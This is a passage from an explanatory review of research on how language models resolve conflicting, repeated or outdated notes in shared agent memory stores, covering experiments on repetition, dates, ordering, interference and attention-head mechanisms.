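| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten copies from ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three different wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they are one wire story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

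Almost no model accepted these claims without a report, and all of them accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so the reports determined the answers. Llama 3.2 responded to the number of outlets but not to repetition alone, while phi4 responded to both. Gemini Flash accepted nearly everything after a single report, so copies could add little. Gemini Pro's acceptance rate rose too little between one report and three copies to rule out chance, but it accepted the claims every time after three differently worded reports.

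Gemini Pro's result points to a risk for memory stores where agents summarise each other's notes. A capable model may be less likely to accept a claim repeated in identical text, but these summaries word the same claim differently. In the experiment, the reworded versions were no better evidence than the copies, since nothing indicated that anyone had checked the claim independently.

The note about the shared wire story had almost no effect on the two small models. It cut Gemini Pro's acceptance of false claims from 76 percent to zero, which is too low, because three copies of a report are only as much evidence as one, and the model accepted a single report 64 percent of the time. With the note, Gemini Pro also rejected true claims, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim rather than as information about the number of sources. A plain table that listed the same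 original story for every report worked better than the note for Llama 3.2 and Gemini Flash, which then accepted 42 and 49 percent of the false claims. A false note that the copies were independent didn't significantly raise acceptance in any model.

Copies affect the models' answers even when they aren't forced to choose between true and false. When phi4 could answer "Unsure", it did so for 68 percent of claims with one report and 4 percent of claims with three copies. Gemini Pro's rate fell from 89 percent to 41 percent.

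However, no report in this experiment contradicted the claim. The experiment shows how repetition makes a model accept an unopposed error, as in the billing store between 6 and 20 March, before Agent C's test. It doesn't show how a model chooses between three copies of an error and a correction.

Metales and colleagues also tried removing copies from the model's input. They inserted claims into real news articles, linked the articles that seemed to derive from one another, and gave the model only the earliest article from each group. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57 to 9 percent when the other articles were copies, and from 67 to 14 percent when a language model had reworded them. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and about 10 for Llama 3.2, whose acceptance of true claims had also depended on repetition.

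Comparing wording linked none of the reworded articles. The method that did link them checks how many of the names, numbers and quotations in a later article are missing from an earlier one, and treats the later article as a copy if few are missing. This method would be risky in a memory store. As Metales and colleagues note, it can't distinguish a report that repeats an earlier one from a report that contradicts it, and a correction usually mentions the same things as the error. A store that kept only the earliest note of each group could discard the correction. It would be safer to record, when an agent writes a note, which earlier note the information came from.

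### When the model knows where a claim came from

With such a record, a model could in principle calculate how much independent evidence the reports provide, and the newest commercial models can. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources and stated in the prompt how reliable the reports were, which ones shared a source and how strongly they depended on each other. The models answered with a probability, which the researchers compared with the exact one. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three exact copies as 2.9 independent reports instead of one. Part of the gap may be because Opus and Sol could reason before answering, while Haiku had its reasoning switched off.

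Instructing the models to count each source only once improved Haiku's answers when the reports from a source were copies, but made them worse by about the same amount when the reports were independent observations. Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly, and their answers also got worse for independent reports because they discarded good evidence. The same could happen in a memory store. If Agent C tests the billing service on two days, both notes should count even though they have the same author.

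*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) found that models can recognise a difference between sources without acting on it. In each scenario, two sources disagreed, and the prompt described how often each had been right before. The researchers asked the model which source had the better record and, in a separate prompt, which claim it supported. Then they swapped the two records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5 percent of the time, but the swap had no net effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time and always chose that source's claim.

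The same scenarios varied whether the reports came from separate observations or repeated a single one, as when Agent B passed on Agent A's figure. This difference shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. The newer model was therefore not more sensitive to every kind of evidence, perhaps because the sources' records had already settled its choice.

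Most notes have no track record and at best a label for their author. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) tested two such labels on exam questions that a model had first answered correctly. One added sentence said that either a subject expert or most people had chosen a certain wrong option. Across four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the expert label switched 41.1 percent of the answers to that option, and the majority label switched 12.5 percent. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter. The majority label's weak effect fits the finding in *Whose Facts Win?* that two names above one table changed little. A majority seems to have much less influence when the prompt only mentions it than when its claims are repeated in the text.

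Giving the source's accuracy as a number had mixed effects. As the stated accuracy of a wrong source rose from 20 to 90 percent, the share of answers that changed rose from 1.3 to 58.6 percent for Gemma 4 31B, but stayed between 25 and 29 percent for Qwen3-32B. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models read a prediction from a source that the prompt described as right 25 percent of the time on four-option questions, which is no better than guessing. Both models moved towards the source's answer, even when its stated accuracy was 0 percent, which should have ruled the answer out. Labelling an old note as unreliable may therefore not remove its influence if the store still shows it to the reader.

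### Whether a group corrects as easily as it misleads

A majority of notes can also be right, for instance when several agents have recorded a correction and one repeats the old error. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, compared the effects of correct and incorrect majorities. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions, then answered again after seeing six short messages from simulated colleagues, such as "I think this answer is (B)". In the baseline condition, three colleagues gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six gave the right answer or all six gave the same wrong one.

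When the colleagues agreed on a wrong answer, the models gave up a correct answer 62.9 percent of the time, up from 15.6 percent in the baseline. When the colleagues agreed on the right answer, the models corrected a wrong one 51.5 percent of the time, up from 32.7 percent. Qu et al. conclude that agreement misleads models much more easily than it corrects them.

The comparison of these increases exaggerates the difference, because the baseline already leans towards the right answer. Going from there to six right colleagues adds three votes for it. Going to six wrong colleagues removes all three and puts six votes behind a single wrong option that had at most one before. It is fairer to compare the final rates:

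| Model | Gave up a right answer when all six were wrong | Corrected a wrong answer when all six were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |

Three of the four models were still easier to mislead, while Qwen2.5-7B followed the group almost every time in both directions. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that even this comparison is flawed, because the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, which may have made the right answers less convincing.

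Other evidence is mixed. In tests by Jin and colleagues, ChatGPT had a memorization ratio of 51 percent when its prior was wrong and the passage was truthful, but only 18 percent when its prior was right and the passage was misleading. This also suggests that ChatGPT is easier to mislead than to correct. For the other seven models, the two ratios differed by less than ten percentage points. The models in *ClashEval*, by contrast, accepted correct passages much more often than wrong ones. These results probably differ from those of Qu and colleagues because passages contain details a model can check against what it learned, whereas the simulated colleagues gave only a letter. If so, models should accept a correction more often when it includes supporting evidence, such as the date and result of Agent C's test, but none of these experiments tested this.

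Labelling one of the six colleagues a "team leader" or something similar had only a small effect. The models followed labelled colleagues more often as their number rose from one to five, but in that test all the unlabelled colleagues gave the opposite answer, so adding labels also added votes for the labelled colleagues' answer.

Qu and colleagues tried two common prompts to make the models more careful. When asked to think step by step, the models gave up right answers to a unanimous wrong group 36.5 percent of the time, down from 63.9 percent, but they also corrected fewer of their own errors. When asked to reconsider after answering, they gave up right answers to such a group 41.2 percent of the time, but successful corrections under a unanimous right group fell from 52.7 to 33.4 percent. Both prompts mostly made the models less willing to change their answers. With either prompt, an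 agent that already holds the figure of 100 would also be less willing to accept Agent C's 600.

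## Experiments on order, dates and repeated updates

Nothing in the wording of Note 4 marks it as better than the three notes that contradict it. Its only visible advantage is that it is newer, which a reader can tell from its position in the context and from its date. The reader can't see when an entry was added to the store unless the software prints that too.

### Position in the context

The best-known experiment on position is *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave models a set of passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied its position. Models answered best when that passage came first or last, and worst when it was in the middle.

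Some later models find a single fact almost equally well wherever it appears in their context. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) separated finding a fact from reasoning with it. Once Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B had found the relevant information, their accuracy hardly depended on its position. In *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and open models with about 70 billion parameters always gave the right value from a 320-line text in which that value never changed. But *Not All Needles Are Found*, a study of models such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, still reports that reliability varies with the placement of facts. Even so, a model with five short notes in its context should have little trouble finding any one of them.

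Contradictory facts raise a different problem, because a model that finds all of them still has to choose. In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfalı and Östling (2025) planted three incompatible statements in 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. One set named Dralveth, Fyrundell and Zequarith as the capital of the fictional country Xaltruvia. No answer was right, so any steady preference had to come from the presentation or the names themselves. They varied the order of the statements, their place in the text and how often each one appeared. For eight open models, they recorded which answer the model rated most likely, and for two small commercial models, they used the written answers.

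The table shows each model's probability of choosing the last of the three statements divided by its probability of choosing the first, when each statement appeared once. A figure above 1 means the model was more likely to choose the last statement. The figures in the second and third columns are approximate because they come from multiplying two of the paper's estimates.

| Model | Together at the start of the text | Together at the end | Near the end, spaced apart |
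|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.8 | 25 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.2 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.5 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.0 | 15 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1 | 1.5 | 14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.4 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

The paper's abstract lists recency among the models' biases, but its results section reports no general recency effect. The results partly support both descriptions. When the statements were near the end with other text between them, nine of the ten models favoured the last one. When they were together at the start, most models favoured the first or had no clear preference. The middle column is closest to a memory prompt, where a short list of notes comes just before the question. In that column, six models favoured the last statement and four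 favoured the first.

These preferences depend on how researchers measure them. When the statements appeared together at the start, Gemma-2-9B rated the first one most likely far more often than the last. But in its written answers for the same layout, it favoured the last by about 50 to 1.

Repetition had a more consistent effect. Stating a claim five times instead of once multiplied the odds that the model chose it by between 2 and 63, depending on the open model. The names also affected the choice, although they were all invented. On the geography question, Llama-3.1-8B was about twelve times as likely to choose Dralveth as Zequarith. A similar bias could affect a choice between 100 and 600, but the experiment didn't test numbers.

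Listing notes from oldest to newest, so that the correction comes last, will therefore help some models and harm others. It makes sense to test the order on the model that will read the notes. Murshed's results with reversed entries also suggest this.

### How often the model mentions the contradiction

Kurfalı and Östling also counted how often the models' written answers revealed the conflict. On average, 82.6 percent of the answers gave a single name, 14.2 percent gave more than one, and 3.1 percent declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. Gemma-2-9B gave a single name in 98.2 percent of its answers. Llama-3.3-70B gave more than one name in 30.7 percent of its answers, the highest share of any model. Kurfalı's later talk, *Conflict Blindness* (2026), distinguished this failure to reveal the conflict from hallucination, in which nothing in the context supports the answer. Here part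 of the context does support it, so a user who checks the answer against one source will find it confirmed.

Qwen2.5-32B sometimes detected the contradiction but gave inconsistent reasons for its choice. Its explanation favored the most recent statement in one arrangement of a text and the most frequent statement in another.

Two larger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, did much better. In a trial with 50 of the texts, they consistently noticed the contradiction and usually refused to choose. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) found that newer models often do worse. They planted two conflicting names in collections of news articles and asked each of twelve models 2,400 questions for each length of text. GPT-5.2 never reported both names with 1,000 words of news, and did so 13 times with 25,000 words. The best result for any model was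 23 times out of 2,400, or about 1 percent.

Several features of the experiment made models less likely to report a conflict. The prompt asked for only the full name, and models that can reason before answering used their lowest reasoning setting. The conflicting facts were also incidental. For example, an article might mention a band's original singer only because he had praised someone's work. When the researchers removed the request for a bare name, models reported more of the conflicts but still missed a large majority. Östling and Kurfalı also cite work by Lovering and colleagues in which the best models found about 60 percent of planted contradictions when asked to look for them. An agent filling in a form or a settings file usually has to return a bare value, so its conditions resemble those of the test that asked for only a name.

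The study mainly compared languages and doesn't report which position won. The researchers swapped the languages of the two names and kept everything else the same, including the order of the articles. If the answer followed the language, they counted a win for that language. Russian lost to each of the other four languages. With GPT-5 mini and long texts, for example, English beat Russian 93 times and lost 4 times. The models could find the same facts in Russian when nothing contradicted them, so poor reading of Russian doesn't explain the result. Several models also favoured the language of the question. Language decided fewer than one in ten cases, but if a team's agents write notes in different languages, the language of a note can affect whether a model believes it, regardless of whether the note is right.

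### Date labels

Dates are easier to study in isolation, because a researcher can change the date on a passage and leave the rest alone. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* They studied *reranking*, a step in some systems where a language model sorts the retriever's results by relevance before they go to the reader.

Seven models first sorted 100 passages for each query. The researchers then added an invented publication date to every passage, from 1 January 1926 for the first passage, through 1927 for the second, to 2025 for the last, and the models sorted the list again. The prompt asked only about relevance, so the dates should have made no difference to most queries. After the second sorting, the average date of the top ten passages was 0.8 to 4.8 years later, depending on the model and the set of queries, and one passage moved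 by 95 places.

The average shift is small, since the top ten would have become 90 years newer if the models had sorted purely by date. The design also exaggerates the effect. The best passages received the oldest dates, so any reshuffling of the top ten makes it look newer, even if the dates didn't cause it. Fang and colleagues don't describe a second run with the same date on every passage, which would have shown how much of the shift came from the dates.

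They also tested pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They dated the passage a model had preferred 1980 and the other 2025. LLaMA3-8B then changed its preference in 25 percent of pairs, LLaMA3-70B in 21 percent, Qwen2.5-7B in 12 percent and Qwen2.5-72B in 9 percent. These figures have the same weakness, because adding any text to a pair can change a close decision. But they are more relevant to a store, where an error and its correction often match the question equally well.

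In the billing store, a modest preference for later dates would help, because it would move Note 4 above the other three. It would do harm if Agent B wrote another summary on 22 March and copied the figure of 100 from its old notes, because that summary would have the latest date but the wrong limit.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested how dates affect a model's answer, rather than how it ranks passages. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance had been reversed, in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. One was the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which had required judges to defer to federal agencies. The researchers asked models about the current guidance, then repeated the questions each model had answered correctly, this time with one outdated document in the context. The document overturned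 30 percent of correct answers from a Llama model and 37 percent from a Qwen model. When the models were told to follow the document, the figures rose to 66 and 75 percent. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers after reading a single outdated document.

For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and varied only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. The guidance still applied on one date and had already been replaced on the other. Changing the date altered few answers. When the researchers added a statement of when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the right answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 when the statement was a sentence and in all 50 when it was a small table. Smaller models improved less.

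The weak response to dates alone is partly reasonable, because a document from 2019 may still be correct in 2026, and nothing in the prompt showed that this one wasn't. When a memory store holds both the old and the new value, the newer note is itself evidence of a change. The experiment included no newer note, so it may underestimate how much dates help when two dated notes disagree.

The explicit statement worked, which suggests that when software updates a store, it could add "applied until 20 March" to the old entry instead of relying on the reader to compare dates. If the update corrects an error, the label should say that the old value was never true. Ahmed and colleagues tested only guidance that had once been valid, so their results don't show how well this second label would work.

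### Many values for one fact

The experiments so far put two or three rival values in the context, but a store that keeps every version of a fact, such as a project's deadline or a patient's blood pressure, may hold dozens. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested whether models can still give the latest one. They borrowed the design from psychology, where *proactive interference* means that earlier learning makes later learning harder to remember.

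The model reads a stream of entries, each of which gives a new value to one of several categories, or *keys*. A small version with three keys and four values each looks like this:

> landform: valley; tool: chisel; visual art: mosaic; tool: ruler; landform: dune; visual art: fresco; landform: moraine; tool: hammer; visual art: collage; tool: plunger; visual art: seascape; landform: plain

The model must give the current value of each key, which is the last one in the stream: "plain", "plunger" and "seascape". A typical error is to answer "hammer" for the tool, which was correct until a later update replaced it.

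In the full experiment there were 46 keys with between 3 and 400 values each, so the longest streams had 18,400 entries. The task requires no outside knowledge, and the prompt states that the values keep changing. Even so, accuracy fell as the number of values grew, roughly along the line

accuracy ≈ *a* − *b* · log(*n*),

where *n* is the number of values per key, and *a* and *b* differ between models. On such a line, every doubling of *n* costs the same number of percentage points, so an increase from 3 values to 6 does as much damage as one from 200 to 400. Larger models declined more slowly. At 400 values per key, the largest group still did fairly well, while all but one of the medium-sized models had fallen to zero.

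When there were few values, most errors were values from just before the last one. As the number of values rose, the errors came from further back in the stream. With the most values, the models also gave values that had never appeared, and they often gave one of the first few values of a key.

Longer streams are harder for several reasons, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a fixed length. All 46 keys appeared in the stream with at least 125 values each, but the number of keys in the question varied. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report values for two keys, and right less than 5 percent of the time when it had to report them for all 46. Since the streams were equally long, length can't explain this difference. The result also makes the experiment less alarming for memory stores, where a question usually concerns one fact.

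Instructions to ignore old values hardly helped. Late in the stream, the researchers inserted an instruction to forget all previous values of a key. At 100 values per key, this improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and it made GPT-4.1-mini less accurate. Many of the remaining errors were now values from just before the instruction, as if it had drawn attention to them. In another prompt, the researchers asked the model to work out where the answers would be. The models correctly placed the answers at the end of the stream but reported them no more accurately.

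The researchers did improve performance by inserting an invented exchange partway through the stream. In it, a user asks for the current values and the assistant supplies them. A new request follows with the rest of the stream. The model then treated the earlier entries as part of a finished task. With this prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 values per key as it had at 30 to 45 without it. For a memory store, the equivalent is to leave old values out of the context unless the question is about the past.

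### Newer models on the same task

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, repeated the test on 39 models, again with 46 categories, and added a second question. They asked for the last value in each category in some prompts and the first in others. With 3 values per category, the models got about 94 percent right on both questions. With 300 values, they got 25 percent of the first values right and 3 percent of the last.

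Every model did better on first values, but by very different margins. The paper summarises each model's results in a score that gives equal weight to each tenfold increase in the number of values. Divided by the highest possible score, it becomes an average accuracy:

| Model | First value | Last value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 53% |
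| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 36% |
| o1 | 99% | 12% |

The last-value score for o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, should be interpreted with caution. Perfect accuracy at 3 values and zero accuracy from 10 values onwards would produce the same score. A model that can recall first values from a stream of 300 is unlikely to confuse ten values so completely. It may have failed to produce a usable answer, since over 40 percent of all the errors on last values were missing answers. Wang and Sun had a related problem with reasoning models, which ran out of room for their output at about 100 values.

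Guo and colleagues asked an easier question, about a single variable that the text had changed repeatedly. GPT-4o began to make errors with 64 old values in the context. With 256, it returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, even though it was allowed to reason briefly first. GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. Together with the fixed-length test, these results suggest that much of the difficulty in the original experiment came from having to report 46 values at once. A current commercial model should have no trouble naming the last of two or three clearly ordered values for one fact.

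Strong models still made many errors on more complex records. Guo and colleagues wrote warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations, such as moving parcels between 16 slots, and asked models what was in a given slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and nine of its other answers were cut off by a limit on output length. Both models got all 40 right when the prompt gave them the final state instead of the history. In these logs, the contents of one slot depend on earlier moves through others, so finding the last value is not enough. The logs resemble an agent's raw work log more than a list of facts, and the results are a reason to store the current state alongside such a log.

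### What counts as the latest text

The experiments on repeated updates rule out the simple claim that models prefer whatever they read last. The prompt asked for the last value of each key, so a strong preference for late text would have produced high scores. Instead, the models returned earlier values. At low levels of interference they did favour values near the end of the stream, but they couldn't reliably separate the last value from the ones just before it.

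Another experiment by Guo and colleagues shows that a model can follow the latest *mention* of a value instead of the latest *update*. In dialogues about food, music and learning, a user changed a preference several times, and the model had to give the current one. When the user mentioned an old preference again shortly before the question, Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old preference 75 to 95 percent of the time. Some of those mentions could be read as the user returning to the old preference, so the researchers also tried wording that marked it as no longer current, and the rate fell to 25.5 percent.

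They then kept the wording fixed and moved only the clearly outdated mention. When it was closer to the question, Qwen2.5-7B gave the old answer 36.7 percent of the time, up from 14.8 percent. GPT-4o never gave the old answer in either case.

The order of the values in a correction may therefore matter when a small model reads it. If the effect in the dialogues also holds within a single note, which none of these studies tested, it is safer to end with the right value ("The earlier figure of 100 is wrong; the limit is 600") than with the error ("The limit is 600; the earlier figure of 100 is wrong"). Stronger models may not need this precaution, but it doesn't make the note any longer.

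The order of whole notes can cause the same problem. If one of Agent B's copies comes after Agent C's correction in the context, it mentions the old value late, and unlike the mentions in the milder test, it has no label marking 100 as out of date.

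## Evidence from inside the model

When a model follows the wrong note, its answer doesn't show whether it lost the right value or still had it but used the wrong one. With an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can look for the cause inside the network. They record the numbers that each part produces, change some of them, and check whether the answer changes.

### How two answers compete

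A model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. A series of layers then adds to these lists. Each layer has *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP block, which processes one token's list at a time. The MLP blocks supply much of what the model learned in training.

An attention head computes a *query* for the current token and a *key* for each earlier one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the key to a label on the information that the token offers. The better a token's key matches the query, the larger that token's share of the head's attention. The shares add up to 1, and the head combines the information from the tokens in those proportions. One common type, the *induction head*, finds an earlier occurrence of the current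 token and copies what came after it, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains. If a note contains "The service allows 600" and "The service allows" appears again later, such a head can copy the 600.

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score for every possible next token. Each part of the model adds to that list, so researchers can estimate how much each one contributed to the scores of two rival answers. The invented figures below describe a model that learned a limit of 100 in training but has a note in its context giving the limit as 600.

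| Part of the model | Adds to the score of 600 | Adds to the score of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that copy from the note | +4.0 | 0 |
| Parts that supply the learned answer | 0 | +3.0 |
| A head that reduces copying | −0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The odds between two answers are *e* raised to the difference in their scores. Here the difference is 0.5, so the odds are about 1.65 to 1 in favor of 600, a probability of 62 percent. If a researcher triples the effect of the last head, the score of 600 falls to 2.5, while the score of the learned answer, 100, stays the same. The model then gives 100 with a probability of 62 percent.

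### Memory heads and context heads

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found much the same arrangement in a real model, GPT-2 small. The study used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and compared the scores of "Google" and "Apple". The model gave the copied word, here "Google", the higher score in 96 percent of 10,000 prompts. Two of this early model's 144 attention heads accounted for about 70 percent of the heads' total reduction in the copied word's advantage. Both attended to the copied word and lowered its score, but did little to raise the score of the true one. Multiplying that attention by five raised the share of factual answers from 4 to 50 percent.

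Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, proposed a more general division between *memory heads*, which supply the answer learned in training, and *context heads*, which supply the one in the text. To find these heads, they ran a model on a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and again with "Rome" replaced by a blank. They then repeated the first run with one head's output taken from the second, and measured how much the preference for "Rome" changed.

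Next, they switched off the heads that most hindered the answer they wanted, by setting those heads' outputs to zero. Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, switching off the heads that hindered answers from training raised the average share of such answers from 49.7 to 93.7 percent. Switching off the heads that hindered answers from the context raised the share of those answers from 50.3 to 88.8 percent. Switching off the heads they had found using facts about capitals also worked for other facts, such as official languages, though often less well.

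Two attempts to reproduce Ortu and colleagues' results confirmed the main measurements but weakened the interpretation. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one, so that copying gave the right answer. Strengthening the same two heads in GPT-2 then made the model less accurate. These heads apparently reduce copying whether or not the copied word is true. Strengthening them would therefore make the model less likely to copy corrections from a memory store, as well as errors.

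Changing randomly chosen heads by moderate amounts had little effect, which is good evidence that the selected heads influence the answer in these models and prompts. A few heads may not have the same influence in other models or on other prompts. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues tried the method on the newer Llama 3.1 8B in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025). Changing the most influential heads raised the share of factual answers only from 15 to 22 percent. Either Llama's heads are less specialised or the method of measuring contributions misses the important ones.

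The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Dotsinski and colleagues turned the repeated sentence into a question, GPT-2 small gave the factual answer about half the time, up from 5 percent, with no change to the network. Part of the original result therefore came from a prompt that favored repetition.

### Whether heads divide so cleanly

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested whether an attention head keeps the same role when the text changes. They gave Gemma-2b, a small open model, false statements about capitals, either in a single sentence or in a coherent paragraph of invented evidence. If a head always favoured the model's memory or always favoured the text, switching it off should move the answer in the same direction in both cases.

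Li and colleagues picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer when the statement was a single sentence. When the statement was a paragraph, removing two of these heads lowered that probability instead. For one head, removal raised the probability by 13 percentage points with the sentence and lowered it by 17 with the paragraph. The researchers call this *superposition*, meaning that one head contributes to both the learned answer and the context's answer, in proportions that depend on the input.

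Changes that helped individually could also cancel out when combined. With a false paragraph in the context, the model gave the learned answer a probability of 3 percent. Changing the most helpful head raised this to 12 percent and changing the top three raised it to 24 percent, but changing the top ten raised it to only 14 percent. Changing an early head alters the input to later heads, which may then behave differently than they did when the researchers tested them alone.

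Their method, *JuICE* (short for "Just Run Twice"), is designed to avoid both problems:

1. Take a few example questions, four in the main experiments, and present each with different kinds of conflicting text.
2. Strengthen or weaken one head at a time. Keep only heads for which the change never reduces the probability of the desired answer, on average, in any kind of conflict, and select the best few, for example five.
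3. For a new question, run the model unchanged and save the outputs of the selected heads.
4. Run it again on the same question, and add a multiple of each saved output to the output of the same head. A positive multiple strengthens the head and a negative one weakens it.

The saved outputs come from an undisturbed run, so changes to early heads can't distort them. The researchers choose the multiples on a separate set of questions.

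The table shows how often two models gave the correct answer from training when given a false paragraph, averaged over six kinds of facts. All the heads were selected using questions about capitals.

| Method | Gemma-2b | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to answer from memory | 10.5% | 19.8% |
| Switching off heads, as Jin and colleagues did | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| JuICE with one run instead of two | 52.7% | 71.1% |
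| JuICE | 73.4% | 83.0% |

Without conflicting text, JuICE hardly changed Gemma's accuracy (from 78.1 to 79.1 percent), but the earlier method of switching heads off lowered it to 61.2 percent. JuICE can also push models toward following the text. On five tests that reward this, it raised Gemma's average from 45.0 to 66.2 percent and Llama-3-8B's from 43.4 to 66.8 percent. The gains varied by test, and Llama-3 still followed only 35.3 percent of passages with swapped names, up from 18.5 percent.

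Li and colleagues also show mathematically how one head can acquire both roles. They consider a network of two layers with one head each, which has to learn two tasks. One is to recall a fact about a subject, and the other is to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a trigger word. In the second head, *C₁* sets how strongly it attends to the word to be copied, and *C₂* how strongly it attends to the subject. *C₃* and *C₄* set how strongly it then raises the score of the copied word and of the learned fact. When a prompt calls for both tasks, the head produces the learned fact if

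exp(*C₁*) · *C₃* < exp(*C₂*) · *C₄*,

and the copied word if the inequality is reversed. The first head provides the information needed for copying. If a researcher removes it, the second head stops copying and recalls the fact instead, so a test of the intact network would have given it the wrong label. This is a proof about a tiny simplified network, but it shows that ordinary training can produce heads with two roles.

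JuICE still requires someone to decide beforehand whether the model should rely on the text or its training. That choice doesn't help with the billing notes, because both 100 and 600 are in the text.

### When both values are in the context

Little research has examined what happens inside a model when it chooses between two values in its context. In one experiment by Jin and colleagues, GPT-2 XL received a prompt containing both the true capital of a country and a false one. It chose the capital it had learned in training 97.6 percent of the time. Measurements of its attention suggested that it mostly copied this answer from the prompt instead of recalling it from the country's name. What a model learned in training may therefore affect which of two notes it copies. However, the true statement came first in the prompt, so its position may also have influenced the choice.

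Related studies address other parts of the problem. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, identified a small group of attention heads that models use to track changes in an entity's properties, but Gemma and Llama represented the information differently. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) ranks heads by how much they favour the answer from one of two passages, to highlight the words an answer is based on. Chattaraj and Raj found that models remember first values better than last ones, but left switching off heads to future work.

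The most direct evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who examined open models on their dialogues about changing preferences. They first trained a *probe*, a simple program that predicts the current preference from the numbers in the model's last layer just before it answers. In dialogues where the model wrongly gave an old preference, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. With 21 candidates, probes trained on shuffled labels scored only 3 to 6 percent. The models had therefore kept information about the current preference, although a probe can't show that they used it.

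The researchers then measured how the heads divided their attention between old and current values. In Qwen, the share for old values was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama, the difference was only 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. The two models are similar in size and made the same kind of error, but this measure could be used to tell right answers from wrong ones only in Qwen.

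Guo and colleagues tested whether attention caused Qwen's errors, using 120 prompts with repeated updates that Qwen had answered with an old value. They then renamed the variable in each prompt's earlier entries so that those entries no longer concerned the question, and Qwen answered correctly. Copying the attention keys of the old entries from the successful run into the failed one closed 49.2 percent of the gap between the two runs' scores. Copying the key of the current entry made the error worse. This suggests that the errors arose mainly because the old entries matched the question too well.

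Pythia-160M is a much smaller model, so every attention head could be tested. Removing the heads that favoured old values corrected 38.4 percent of such errors in new examples, while removing random heads from the same layers corrected 8.7 percent. Repairing the key of the current value corrected 93 percent of errors when the question came straight after the update, but only 9 percent when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came in between. Apparently, a correction can lose its influence because of the text that follows it.

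### Why several old values can win

Guo and colleagues explain the competition with a simplified model in which one head copies each value with a probability equal to its share of attention. If the current value's score is higher than that of each of *k* old values by the same amount Δ, then

P(current) = 1 / (1 + *k* · e^(−Δ)).

With Δ = 1, the current value wins 73 percent of the time against one old value, but only 48 percent against three. In the billing store, all three old notes contain 100, so copying from any of them gives the same wrong answer. The formula may therefore also help explain repetition bias, although the experiments used a series of different values rather than repeated copies of one error.

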